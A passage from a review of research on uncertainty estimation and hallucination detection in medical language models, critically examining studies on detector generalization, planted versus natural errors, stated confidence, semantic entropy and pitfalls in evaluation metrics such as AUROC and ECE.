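Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, had found the same flaw in a general test called RAGTruth. Llama 2 7B made errors in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data, but in only about half of its summaries and answers to questions. A rule that flagged every text written from structured data had an AUROC of 0.712, close to a leading detector's 0.733. On those texts alone, the detector scored 0.395, worse than chance. Combining tasks distorted results less in *Grounding Probes* (2026), where a probe scored 0.894 on the combined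 tasks and averaged 0.859 across the individual tasks.

Transfer between subjects is also poor outside medicine. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested detectors on six areas, including law, finance and science. The average AUROC was 0.783 when detectors were tested on the area they were trained on and 0.563 when they were tested on a different one. The tasks ranged from judging the tone of financial news to finding flaws in computer code, so differences in format may again explain much of the drop.

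Transfer between models may be easier. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes trained on one model's long answers also detected errors in text from other models.

Even a probe that detects errors well may not help correct them. Vankadaru and colleagues changed the activations most closely associated with wrong answers, but these changes did not significantly outperform control changes in any of 16 comparisons.

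### Planted and natural errors

MedHallu and MedHal contain errors that researchers planted. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains that researchers plant errors because natural errors, the ones a model makes in normal use, are infrequent and unpredictable, differ between models and cost a lot to label. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), for example, physicians had to read models' answers about published hospital cases and mark each error.

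Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium* that detectors that do well on planted errors may not do as well on natural ones, because planted errors may carry traces of how researchers made them. Lamarche and colleagues got results consistent with this warning. They tested their detectors on one set of clinical notes in which medical students had planted errors, and on two sets of model-written summaries in which people had marked natural errors. The table gives macro F1 before and after training on MedHal.

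| Model | Planted errors in notes | Natural errors, doctor–patient conversations | Natural errors, patient notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.50 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.95 → 0.98 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.63 |
| MedLlama3 8B | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.53 → 0.53 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.27 |
| HallOumi 8B | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.64 | 0.46 → 0.69 |

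Every model did much better on the planted errors than on the natural ones. Training on MedHal clearly improved HallOumi on both natural sets and Llama 3 8B on one, but it did not help Qwen3 or MedLlama3, and it made OpenBioLLM much worse on patient notes. The natural sets are small, with 95% intervals of up to about 0.08 on either side, so changes of a few hundredths are not meaningful.

The planted set may also be easier because its false sentences all concern a diagnosis, a treatment or a similar decision, while its true sentences are picked at random from the notes. A detector could do well by flagging any sentence about a diagnosis or treatment.

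Natural errors may be harder to detect than planted ones. The model that wrote MedHallu's false answers had the correct answer in its prompt and departed from it by design. A natural error often comes from something a model has learned wrongly, and a judge trained on similar text may have learned the same thing. Some natural errors are ones a model repeats with confidence, which *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls "stubborn". Planting an error does not reproduce the model's internal state during a stubborn error, so a probe trained on planted errors may never be trained on that state.

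Making planted errors more realistic may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted mistakes in worked multiplication problems, and these covered nearly all the mistakes the model itself made. Training on them still did not teach the model to correct its own mistakes. However, the study tested correction, which may be harder to learn than detection.

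There is some evidence that training detectors on planted errors improves their performance on real text. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained on errors planted in scientific peer reviews found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews. The same model had found 19 of them before training, so the main benefit was fewer false alarms, which fell from 29.5% to 22.1% of the sound reviews. The trained detector still flagged 272 reviews, of which 252 were sound. Claude Opus 4.7, with only a prompt, found 17 of the 20 errors and wrongly flagged about three sound reviews (0.3%).

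## Do exam results carry over to clinical work?

Exam results carry over to clinical work only partly. An exam question supplies the facts needed to answer it, and only one answer counts as correct. In clinical work, patients describe symptoms vaguely, records have gaps, and doctors often have to act while several diagnoses are still possible. Agreement between repeated answers still helped when models answered questions about medical images. But in simulated consultations, stated confidence did slightly better than agreement, and on hospital records, neither stated confidence nor token probability was better than chance.

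### Ambiguous questions

A model can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question doesn't contain enough information (aleatoric uncertainty). "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" has different answers for a healthy adult and for someone with kidney disease, so even a model with complete medical knowledge should be uncertain. Asking the patient for more details can resolve aleatoric uncertainty but not epistemic uncertainty.

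In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty methods can detect ambiguous questions. They had a language model rewrite questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedExQA to be vaguer by removing details, using more general words or adding a mild contradiction. One original question gives a pregnant woman's age, stage of pregnancy, vital signs and examination results. The rewritten version says only that a pregnant woman feels pain while urinating and that home remedies have not helped. Two people checked 200 of the rewritten questions and accepted 96% as ambiguous.

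The researchers then trained a probe to tell clear questions from vague ones using the model's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. The table gives the AUROC on the MedQA questions, here the probability that a vague question gets a higher uncertainty score than a clear one. For "stated clarity", the model rated how clear the question was.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | BioMistral 7B |
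|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Stated clarity | 0.828 | 0.749 | 0.546 | 0.755 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.557 | 0.497 | 0.634 | 0.585 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.548 | 0.560 | 0.612 | 0.445 |

Across all three question sets, the probe scored between 0.89 and 1.00, and semantic entropy between 0.45 and 0.62. But semantic entropy is meant to detect wrong answers, and this test did not measure that. Qwen answered about 49% of the vague MedQA questions correctly and about 59% of the clear ones. Suppose a perfect error detector gave every wrong answer a score of 1 and every right answer a score of 0. Its AUROC for detecting vague questions would be

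0.5 + (0.51 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.55

which is almost exactly what semantic entropy scored. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether semantic entropy can find wrong answers to vague questions.

The probe's nearly perfect scores may also come from detecting length or style rather than ambiguity. A language model wrote all the vague questions, which tend to be shorter and use everyday language, while the clear ones come from exams. Detectors trained on MedHallu may similarly have learned how its false answers are written. Liu and colleagues did not compare the probe with a simple measure such as word count. In one example, a question about an itchy rash had an ambiguity score of 0.82, which fell to 0.39 when the user added details in equally everyday language. The details also made the question longer, so length may have affected the score.

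In a second experiment, when the probe flagged a question, the system replaced it with the clear original, as if the user had supplied the missing details. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.5 percentage points. Every question in this experiment was vague, so a system that always asked for clarification would have done about as well. The gain shows that the missing details matter, but not that the probe correctly identifies which questions need clarification. Real patients may also be unable to supply the details an exam question contains.

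### Warnings about missing information

A confidence score should change with the evidence. Suppose a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. Appendicitis, food poisoning and a urinary tract infection are all possible, so confidence in any one of them should be low. If the patient then mentions watery diarrhea, confidence in appendicitis should fall. If the patient's wife and daughter became ill after the same restaurant meal, confidence in gastroenteritis, an infection of the stomach and gut, should rise sharply.

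*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning note in the prompt lowers a model's stated confidence. Five models were given 500 MedMCQA questions with no note or with one of three notes. The strongest note said that the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis and told the model to answer cautiously if uncertain. In the table, confident errors are wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80%, as a share of all questions. Each cell gives the result without a note, then with the strongest note.

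| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.2% |

The notes did not remove any facts from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed, so a well-calibrated model's confidence should not have dropped much. This weakens Tahermazandarani and colleagues' conclusion that the models fail to take uncertainty into account. GPT-5's confidence was close to its accuracy with and without the notes. The other models were overconfident even without them, as most models were in earlier tests of stated confidence on exam questions.

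The notes also had more effect than the averages suggest. GPT-4o mini stated more than 80% confidence in about 84% of its wrong answers without a note, and in 51% with the strongest note. The cut-off could explain part of this drop, since a small reduction in confidence from just above 80% to just below it would count as an improvement.

In a second test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option for 38% of the questions, GPT-5 for 19% and Llama for 16%. The researchers treat any other choice as a failure to recognize missing information. However, the questions still contained all the patient's details, so a model that knew the answer could reasonably reject "insufficient information". An option such as "None of the above" would have been fairer.

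When the correct option is missing, a model's confidence is more informative than its choice of option. GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% on these, and only 19% of its responses were confident errors. Llama's rose from 91% to 97%, although its token probability for the chosen option averaged only 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if all four options were equally likely. Token probability might have been a better warning than stated confidence, but the study doesn't report it for the original questions, so we can't tell whether it fell.

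### Confidence during a consultation

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* comes closer to how a doctor gathers information because it reveals each case in stages. It tested 27 methods on 583 cases from DDXPlus (synthetic patients), MediTOD (doctor–patient dialogues) and MedQA (with the answer options removed). Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 received the first 1% of each case (one exchange or sentence), then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and all of it. At each stage, the model made a diagnosis and each method scored it. Accuracy rose steadily as the models received more information.

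The table gives the AUROC of the best existing method of each type. The researchers did not test token probabilities on GPT-4.1.

| Model and cases | Token probability | Consistency | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, DDXPlus | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 |
| Llama 3.1, MediTOD | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3.1, MedQA | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4.1, DDXPlus | – | 0.622 | 0.682 |
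| GPT-4.1, MediTOD | – | 0.593 | 0.628 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | – | 0.667 | 0.642 |

Stated confidence did best on both dialogue sets, by a small margin of 0.008 to 0.060, and worst on MedQA. But the researchers chose the best of 13 consistency methods and the best of only four self-assessment methods, so the selection probably favored consistency. Stated confidence may have done better on the dialogues because it can reflect whether the patient has said enough, while a model's answers can agree even when it has little information, as in the fever example.

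The researchers also measured whether average confidence rose with average accuracy across the six stages. For GPT-4.1's basic stated confidence, the correlation was at least 0.98 on every set. But the correlations appear to be based on only six points each, and they don't show whether confidence matched accuracy. If accuracy rose from 10% to 50% and confidence rose from 90% to 95%, both in equal steps, the correlation would be 1.0, although the model would be badly overconfident at every stage.

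To measure whether the evidence is sufficient, the researchers developed a method called MedConf:

1. The model makes a diagnosis.
2. It retrieves 15 medical passages about that disease and lists the expected symptoms, with the importance of each.
3. It marks each symptom as supported by the patient's information, missing from it or contradicted by it.
4. It uses these labels to give a confidence score from 0 to 100.

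MedConf checks how well the evidence fits one diagnosis. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, a diagnosis of appendicitis scored only 30, because the fever fits but more decisive symptoms are missing. MedConf had the highest AUROC in all six comparisons, from 0.672 to 0.796, but it doesn't compare the diagnosis with the alternatives. The size of its advantage is also unclear, because the paper gives its AUROC for Llama on DDXPlus as 0.722 in the main results and 0.772 in a later experiment.

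MedConf was also more stable than ordinary stated confidence. When the researchers repeated one or two exchanges from the dialogue in different words, without adding information, stated confidence for the same patient varied by about 48% of its average value. The variation was 24% for agreement, 15% for average token probability and 12% for MedConf. A patient who repeats a symptom could therefore change the model's stated confidence considerably.

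In simulated consultations, the system kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold, and then made a diagnosis.

| Score used | Average utterances | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement | 18.0 | 30% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |
| Stated confidence | 25.0 | 36% |

Token probability was high from the start, so the system stopped too early. A higher threshold would have made it ask more questions. The paper doesn't show how each score performs at different thresholds, so we can't tell how much the results depend on the quality of the score and how much on the choice of threshold. Even the best systems were wrong in nearly two-thirds of the consultations.

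### Token probability and the probability of disease

Doctors often begin with a pre-test probability, which is the estimated chance, before testing, that a patient has a disease. A 20% chance of pneumonia may call for different care from a 90% chance. A token probability measures how likely a model is to produce a particular next word, and it is not guaranteed to match the share of similar patients who have the disease.

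In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could estimate the uncertainty of a diagnosis, using the records of 660 patients at a US medical center. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The researchers converted each patient's vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave it to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B.

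For token probability, the researchers asked the model whether the patient had the disease and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. For stated confidence, they asked it to give the chance of disease as a percentage. They compared both methods with XGBoost, a standard program that combines many small decision trees, which they trained on the original numbers.

The average AUROC was 0.499 for token probability and 0.509 for stated confidence, so neither could distinguish patients with a disease from those without it. XGBoost did better on all three diseases. Token probability did well on MedQA in the test by Bentegeac and colleagues, but they used it to predict whether the model's own answer was right, not which patients were ill. A score that predicts correct answers well does not necessarily estimate disease risk.

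The token probabilities for "Yes" always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, whatever the patient's condition. This narrow range also explains most of the models' calibration error. For sepsis, the ECE was only 0.07 for both models, because a constant estimate of about 33% is fairly close to the 43% of patients who had it. For heart failure, which 11% had, the ECE was 0.21 and 0.25. The narrow range is surprising because the answer probabilities of chat models usually cluster near 100%, so the way Gao and colleagues calculated the scores may have contributed to the result.

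Stated confidence had the opposite problem and could change drastically when one ordinary detail was added. Llama's ECE for heart failure was 0.77, which suggests that its average estimate was close to 90% for a disease that one in nine patients had. Adding the patient's sex to the text lowered the ECE to 0.01, unless the table contains an error.

The models' hidden states contained more useful information than their answers. XGBoost trained on the hidden states did nearly as well on sepsis as XGBoost trained on the original numbers. Both versions learned from patients with known diagnoses, unlike the two simpler scores. The study also used old models and didn't test sample consistency or semantic entropy.

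### Notes without enough evidence

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify clinical notes that lack the evidence for a firm diagnosis. The researchers judged the evidence by published diagnostic criteria for 18 diseases. A system of language models marked the passages that met these criteria in notes from a Boston hospital. The researchers then hid some of these passages in half of the notes, and experts checked that the most likely diagnosis had not changed. The models being tested had to identify the disease and classify the evidence as sufficient or insufficient.

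The researchers tested four open models with 70 billion parameters before and after training them on about 17,000 of these notes, and named the trained versions ConfiDx. Before this training, the best model, a Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, flagged 5.7% of incomplete notes. The trained models flagged 59.4% to 65.8%. The researchers call this share "accuracy" in recognizing uncertainty, but by their formula it is recall rather than overall accuracy.

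Recall doesn't count false alarms, but we can use the reported F1 scores to estimate how often a flag was right. Half of the notes in each set were incomplete, so random flags would be right 50% of the time.

| Models and notes | Incomplete notes flagged | F1 | Flags that were right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained model, Boston | 5.7% | 0.102 | 48% |
| Best trained model, Boston | 65.8% | 0.709 | 77% |
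| Trained models, Minnesota hospital | 49.7% | 0.569 | 67% |
| Trained models, diseases not seen in training | 47.1% | 0.497 | 53% |

The last two rows are averages over the four trained models. The untrained model rarely flagged a note, and its flags were no better than random ones. Training helped considerably on the diseases used in training, and some of the benefit carried over to another hospital, but on new diseases the flags were barely better than chance. Zhou and colleagues describe the models as fairly robust on new diseases because recall was much higher than before training, but most of that increase seems to come from flagging more notes, whether or not they should have been flagged. The trained models may have learned the criteria for particular diseases, or signs that the researchers had hidden a passage, rather than how to judge evidence in general.

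False alarms would also make up a larger share of flags if fewer notes were incomplete. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of US primary care clinics in which 13.6% of visits had missing clinical information. If the same share of notes lacked evidence, or 136 in 1,000, the best trained model would flag about 90 of them and about 170 complete notes, so only about one flag in three would be right.

The researchers also tested larger models on 20 published case reports, giving them the correct diagnosis and its criteria. Accuracy ranged from 0.45 for OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 to 0.65 for DeepSeek-R1. ConfiDx scored 0.80 to 0.90. With only 20 reports, the gap between 0.45 and 0.65 is four cases, so the ranking of the larger models is uncertain. The larger models sometimes misjudged the evidence even when they were given the diagnosis.

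In a further test on 200 notes, physicians recognized uncertainty better than ConfiDx did, and they improved by 10.7% after seeing its output. But they also had a second chance to consider each case, and no comparison group reviewed its own answers without the model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from ConfiDx.

### Medical images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz et al., 2026) tested semantic entropy on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times at temperature 1, and each model grouped its own answers by meaning. The system then rejected questions with high entropy. The stricter cut-off was 0.3 using base-10 logarithms, or about 0.69 nats. This still isn't very strict, since it accepts a question when nine answers agree and the other six agree on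 a different answer.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Questions kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 334 (47%) | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 499 (71%) | 68.3% |

The paper reports 63.8% accuracy for GPT-4.1 after filtering, but its results for the two image sets combine to give 68.3%, which also matches the 13.5-point gain it reports.

Much of the improvement came from rejecting the hardest types of question. GPT-4o correctly answered 82% of questions about what kind of scan an image was, but only 14% of those about what was abnormal. Filtering kept 114 of the 125 questions about the kind of scan and 11 of the 125 about abnormalities. If accuracy within each type had stayed the same, this change in the mix would have raised overall accuracy to about 69%. So roughly 18 of the 25 percentage points gained came from answering fewer questions of the hard types,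 and about seven came from rejecting wrong answers within each type.

Filtering did not help GPT-4.1 with the abnormality questions, which are closest to a radiologist's work. It answered 31 of them consistently but got only three of those right. The other 28 were confidently wrong answers, which repeated sampling also misses on exams. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not consider the models ready for independent diagnosis.

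The method cost about $0.72 per question, of which $0.61 paid for comparing the meanings of the answers. The test used single images. For scans made up of many images, someone had already chosen the most informative one, so results on complete scans could be worse.

### Which exam findings were repeated?

Agreement was also useful on images, but it again failed to detect consistent errors. Most models remained overconfident when a question came with a warning or had no correct option, although GPT-5 was well calibrated on the questions with warnings.

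The methods did not rank the same way in every setting. Consistency usually beat stated confidence on exams, and it did so again on MedQA cases without answer options, but not in the two sets of dialogues. Token probability was clearly better than stated confidence on multiple-choice exams, but worse in the dialogues and no better on hospital records. Neither study of patient records tested semantic entropy, so it is unknown whether its lead on clinical exam questions holds there.

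## How reliable are the comparisons themselves?

Which method performs best in a comparison can depend on how researchers mark the answers, word the prompt and choose the questions. The result is most likely to change in tests with free-text answers. Multiple-choice tests avoid several of these problems, but they don't require deciding whether two clinical statements mean the same thing, which is a difficult part of using semantic entropy in medicine.

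### How marking errors change the results

To calculate an AUROC, researchers first have to mark each answer right or wrong. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used automated marking, most often by a language model or by word overlap with a reference answer. Only 14 of the 61 checked the automated marks against human ones.

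An automated judge can mark a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Either error can make an uncertainty method look better or worse, depending on the confidence score the method gave that answer. Suppose a method gives five right answers scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and five wrong answers scores of 0.95, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows how a single marking error changes the AUROC.

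| What the judge does | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| Marks every answer correctly | 0.80 |
| Marks the wrong answer at 0.95 right | 1.00 |
| Marks the wrong answer at 0.1 right | 0.63 |
| Marks the right answer at 0.9 wrong | 0.67 |
| Marks the right answer at 0.5 wrong | 0.83 |

In medicine, the most harmful grading error occurs when the judge marks a wrong answer with 0.95 confidence as correct. This hides a confident mistake and makes the uncertainty method look better than it is.

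To measure the effect in practice, Ilia and Aziz tested four small Llama and Qwen models on three groups of short general-knowledge questions, one of them deliberately ambiguous. People marked 100 answers for each of the 12 combinations of model and question group. The researchers ranked seven uncertainty methods by AUROC, first using the human marks and then using various automated judges. They sorted the judges into good, medium and poor by how well each matched the human marks. The table shows the best method in five of the combinations. Semantic confidence is the share of sampled answers that do not contradict the model's main answer.

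| Model and questions | Best method by human marks | AUROC | Average rank, good judges | Average rank, medium judges | Average rank, poor judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, TriviaQA | Stated confidence | 0.92 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen 7B, TriviaQA | Semantic confidence | 0.82 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama 8B, ambiguous | P(True) | 0.79 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3B, TriviaQA | Token probability | 0.88 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
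| Llama 3B, unambiguous | Token probability, length-normalized | 0.79 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Ilia and Aziz conclude that marking errors misrepresent the most informative methods most. Their results also fit a different explanation, that marking by poor judges favors scores based on token probabilities. Token probability was the best method in three of the 12 combinations, and its average rank with poor judges was still between 1.2 and 2.1. In the other nine, the best method was stated confidence, P(True) or semantic confidence, and its average rank with poor judges was between 4.4 and 6.4. For Qwen 7B on TriviaQA, the entropy of the sampled answers, without grouping by meaning, came last with an AUROC of 0.67. With poor judges, its AUROC rose to about 0.96 and it usually ranked first.

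Answer length probably explains part of this. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared eight uncertainty methods under seven ways of marking answers. Some common word-overlap measures favor short answers, which also tend to have a higher total probability, so the marks and the confidence scores can agree just because both depend on length. Length alone was a competitive uncertainty score when the researchers marked by word overlap or text similarity, but it ranked last when a language model did the marking. Of the marking methods, language models also agreed best with human marks on 450 answers. The researchers warn against using the same model to mark answers and to measure uncertainty, because its errors may then affect both.

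Marking errors that have nothing to do with the confidence scores are less harmful, since they pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for this:

measured AUROC = true AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p

where p is the chance that the judge gets a mark wrong. If p is 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.90 becomes 0.82 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.58, so the better method still wins. But the formula is exact only when half of the answers are right. If 20% are right, the same error rate turns 0.90 into 0.77, because almost a third of the answers marked right are really wrong. Automated marking can therefore make a method look weaker on hard medical questions than on easier general ones, even if the judge is equally accurate on both.

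Researchers can also favor a method, deliberately or not, through their choice of marking rule. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the rules that most helped each method. G-NLL ranked among the top three methods in 38% of their tests when they averaged over several language model judges, and in 69% under the rules most favorable to it. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

One recommendation is to calculate AUROC separately with several judges and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04, which is larger than some of the leads in medical comparisons. Phillips and colleagues, for example, used a single judge, and semantic entropy's lead on BioASQ was smaller than 0.04 for two of the models they tested. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, but averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share.

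### Different confidence for the same answer

Even with perfect marking, the prompt can change which method performs best. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations of model and question set. They asked each model for a short answer and a probability that the answer was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when calculating its token probability.

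| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, ending in "Answer:" | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the reply | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| The full prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.702 |

On average, stated confidence performs better than token probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. Switching prompts changed the AUROC gap between the methods by an average of 0.189, more than the average gap of 0.145 after the bare question. The better method changed in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in eight of those the difference was statistically clear both before and after the switch. Similarly, the ECE gap shifted by an average of 0.287, and the better method changed in eight combinations. The shift also appeared in larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

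The change in AUROC means that the new prompt changed how the answers ranked by probability, which rescaling the probabilities would not undo. Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, probably because a chat model usually replies to a bare question with a full sentence. A two-word answer then has a low probability even when the model would get the question right. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt.

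Kim and Kang recommend that when a model scores its own output, it should do so under the prompt that produced the answer. Bentegeac and colleagues took both scores from the same reply, so a mismatch between prompts probably does not explain the large lead of token probability in their MedQA test. They also used multiple-choice questions, for which Kim and Kang found a much smaller effect. On those questions, the AUROC gap between methods shifted by 0.043 on average, and the better method never changed.

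Stated confidence also depends on wording. Kim and Kang gave models correct TriviaQA answers in two accepted forms, and the models stated 11 percentage points more confidence in the standard form than in the alternative. A right answer received only about 6 points more than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. If the same happens in medicine, a model could state different confidence in "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for the same drug.

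### What calibration error leaves out

A method that gives every answer the same score can have an ECE of 0, so a study that reports only ECE could rank it above a more useful method. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. Method A gives every answer a confidence of 80%. Method B gives 99% to 70 answers, all of them right, and 70% to the other 30, only 10 of which are right.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Errors found by checking the 30 least certain answers |
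|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 6 of 20, on average |
| Method B | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 20 of 20 |

Method B's confidence scores are too high for its less certain answers, but a doctor who checked those answers would find every error. With Method A, the doctor would have to choose at random which 30 of the tied answers to check.

ECE also changes with accuracy even when the confidence scores stay the same, as when training has made them cluster near 99%. The marking rule therefore affects ECE by changing measured accuracy. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, accuracy fell by about 11 points. With a prompt containing only the question, the ECE gap between stated confidence and token probability changed by 0.181 in favor of token probability. Token probability had mostly been too low and stated confidence too high, so lower accuracy improved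 the ECE of token probability and worsened that of stated confidence. The AUROC gap changed by only 0.033.

### Comparing AUROC between question sets

AUROC still depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, even though it does not have this direct link to accuracy. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right and 25% of hard ones, and its confidence score is high on every easy question and low on every hard one. In all three sets below, a high score means a 95% chance of being right and a low score means a 25% chance.

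| Share of easy questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.64 |

In the hardest set, most of the right answers are lucky guesses whose low scores tie with those of the errors. In the easiest set, more than a third of the errors have high scores. AUROC is highest in the middle, where the two kinds of question are equally common. A fall in AUROC from a general set to a medical one therefore does not show that the score is less informative about any one answer. It is safer to compare methods on the same answers, as Müller and colleagues did, or to compare question sets on which the model is about equally accurate.

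Even on questions of similar difficulty, the best method can depend on how many correct answers a question has. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 methods on five models. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one that accepted any of several right answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They scored each method by how much the remaining answers improved as they rejected the ones it rated least certain. A score of 0 means the method did no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means it did as well as a perfect measure of uncertainty.

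| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.425 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.426 |

Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity in meaning, ranked first on the questions with one right answer. When several answers were acceptable, semantic entropy ranked first and stated confidence fell from second to last. The models were about as accurate on both versions, so difficulty does not explain the change. A model that can produce several right answers may give a different one each time, and methods based on repetition then score these correct answers as uncertain. This may also help explain the weaker results for treatment questions in the 2024 comparison on patient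 cases.

### What multiple choice leaves out

Multiple-choice questions have one accepted answer, need no judge and are less sensitive to the prompt. But lucky guesses limit how well any method can do. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 40, getting ten right by chance. A score that perfectly separates knowledge from guessing would have an AUROC of only 0.93, because each of the ten lucky guesses gets the same value as the 30 unlucky ones.

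The multiple-choice format also makes semantic entropy easier to calculate. *Mind the Gap* grouped answers by the chosen letter, so semantic entropy's lead in that paper does not show how well it would work if a model had to compare clinical statements. Suppose five of ten sampled answers recommend methotrexate, an arthritis drug, at 10 mg once a week, and the other five recommend 10 mg every day, which can be fatal. The entropy should be 0.69, but if the grouping model treats the two recommendations as the same because the drug and amount match, it will be 0, as if all ten answers agreed.

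The instructions to the grouping model can cause such errors. *Calibrated?* told a model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class and to separate answers that recommend different drugs. These rules conflict for bisoprolol and propranolol, which are different drugs in the same class, beta-blockers. Grouping them would hide a medical difference, since propranolol is more dangerous for people with asthma. The instructions also said to ignore differences in level of detail, which a model might take to include the dose. The researchers argue that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one, and they left extensive checking by experts to later work. In the radiology study by Wienholt and colleagues, each model grouped its own answers, so a model that confused two findings when answering could confuse them again when grouping.

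Jones (2025) found that semantic entropy can still be useful when the grouping of answers by meaning is poor. On questions from a British exam in obstetrics and gynaecology, grouping succeeded in only 30% of cases, but semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. In a validation by clinical experts, its AUROC was 0.97. The higher score may come from better marking or an easier selection of questions.

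One version of sample consistency measures similarity with embeddings, which may also miss differences in drugs and doses. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) found that medical answers scored about 50% on semantic similarity but below 6% on an F1 score for specific medical terms, including drug names and dosages. Some of the mismatches may have been harmless differences in wording, but the gap shows that an answer can be on topic but lack the details a prescription depends on.

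The evidence on entailment, the test semantic entropy uses to compare meanings, is less direct. Farquhar and colleagues evaluated entailment tools in a study that included life-science questions. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a harder kind of entailment. In one task, the models read about a patient's diagnosis, drug and dose, then decided whether a claim about the expected benefit followed from the description, contradicted it or did neither. One patient was a woman with severe kidney disease who was taking 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, which is unsafe for her. The claim was that the treatment would help her and protect her kidneys.

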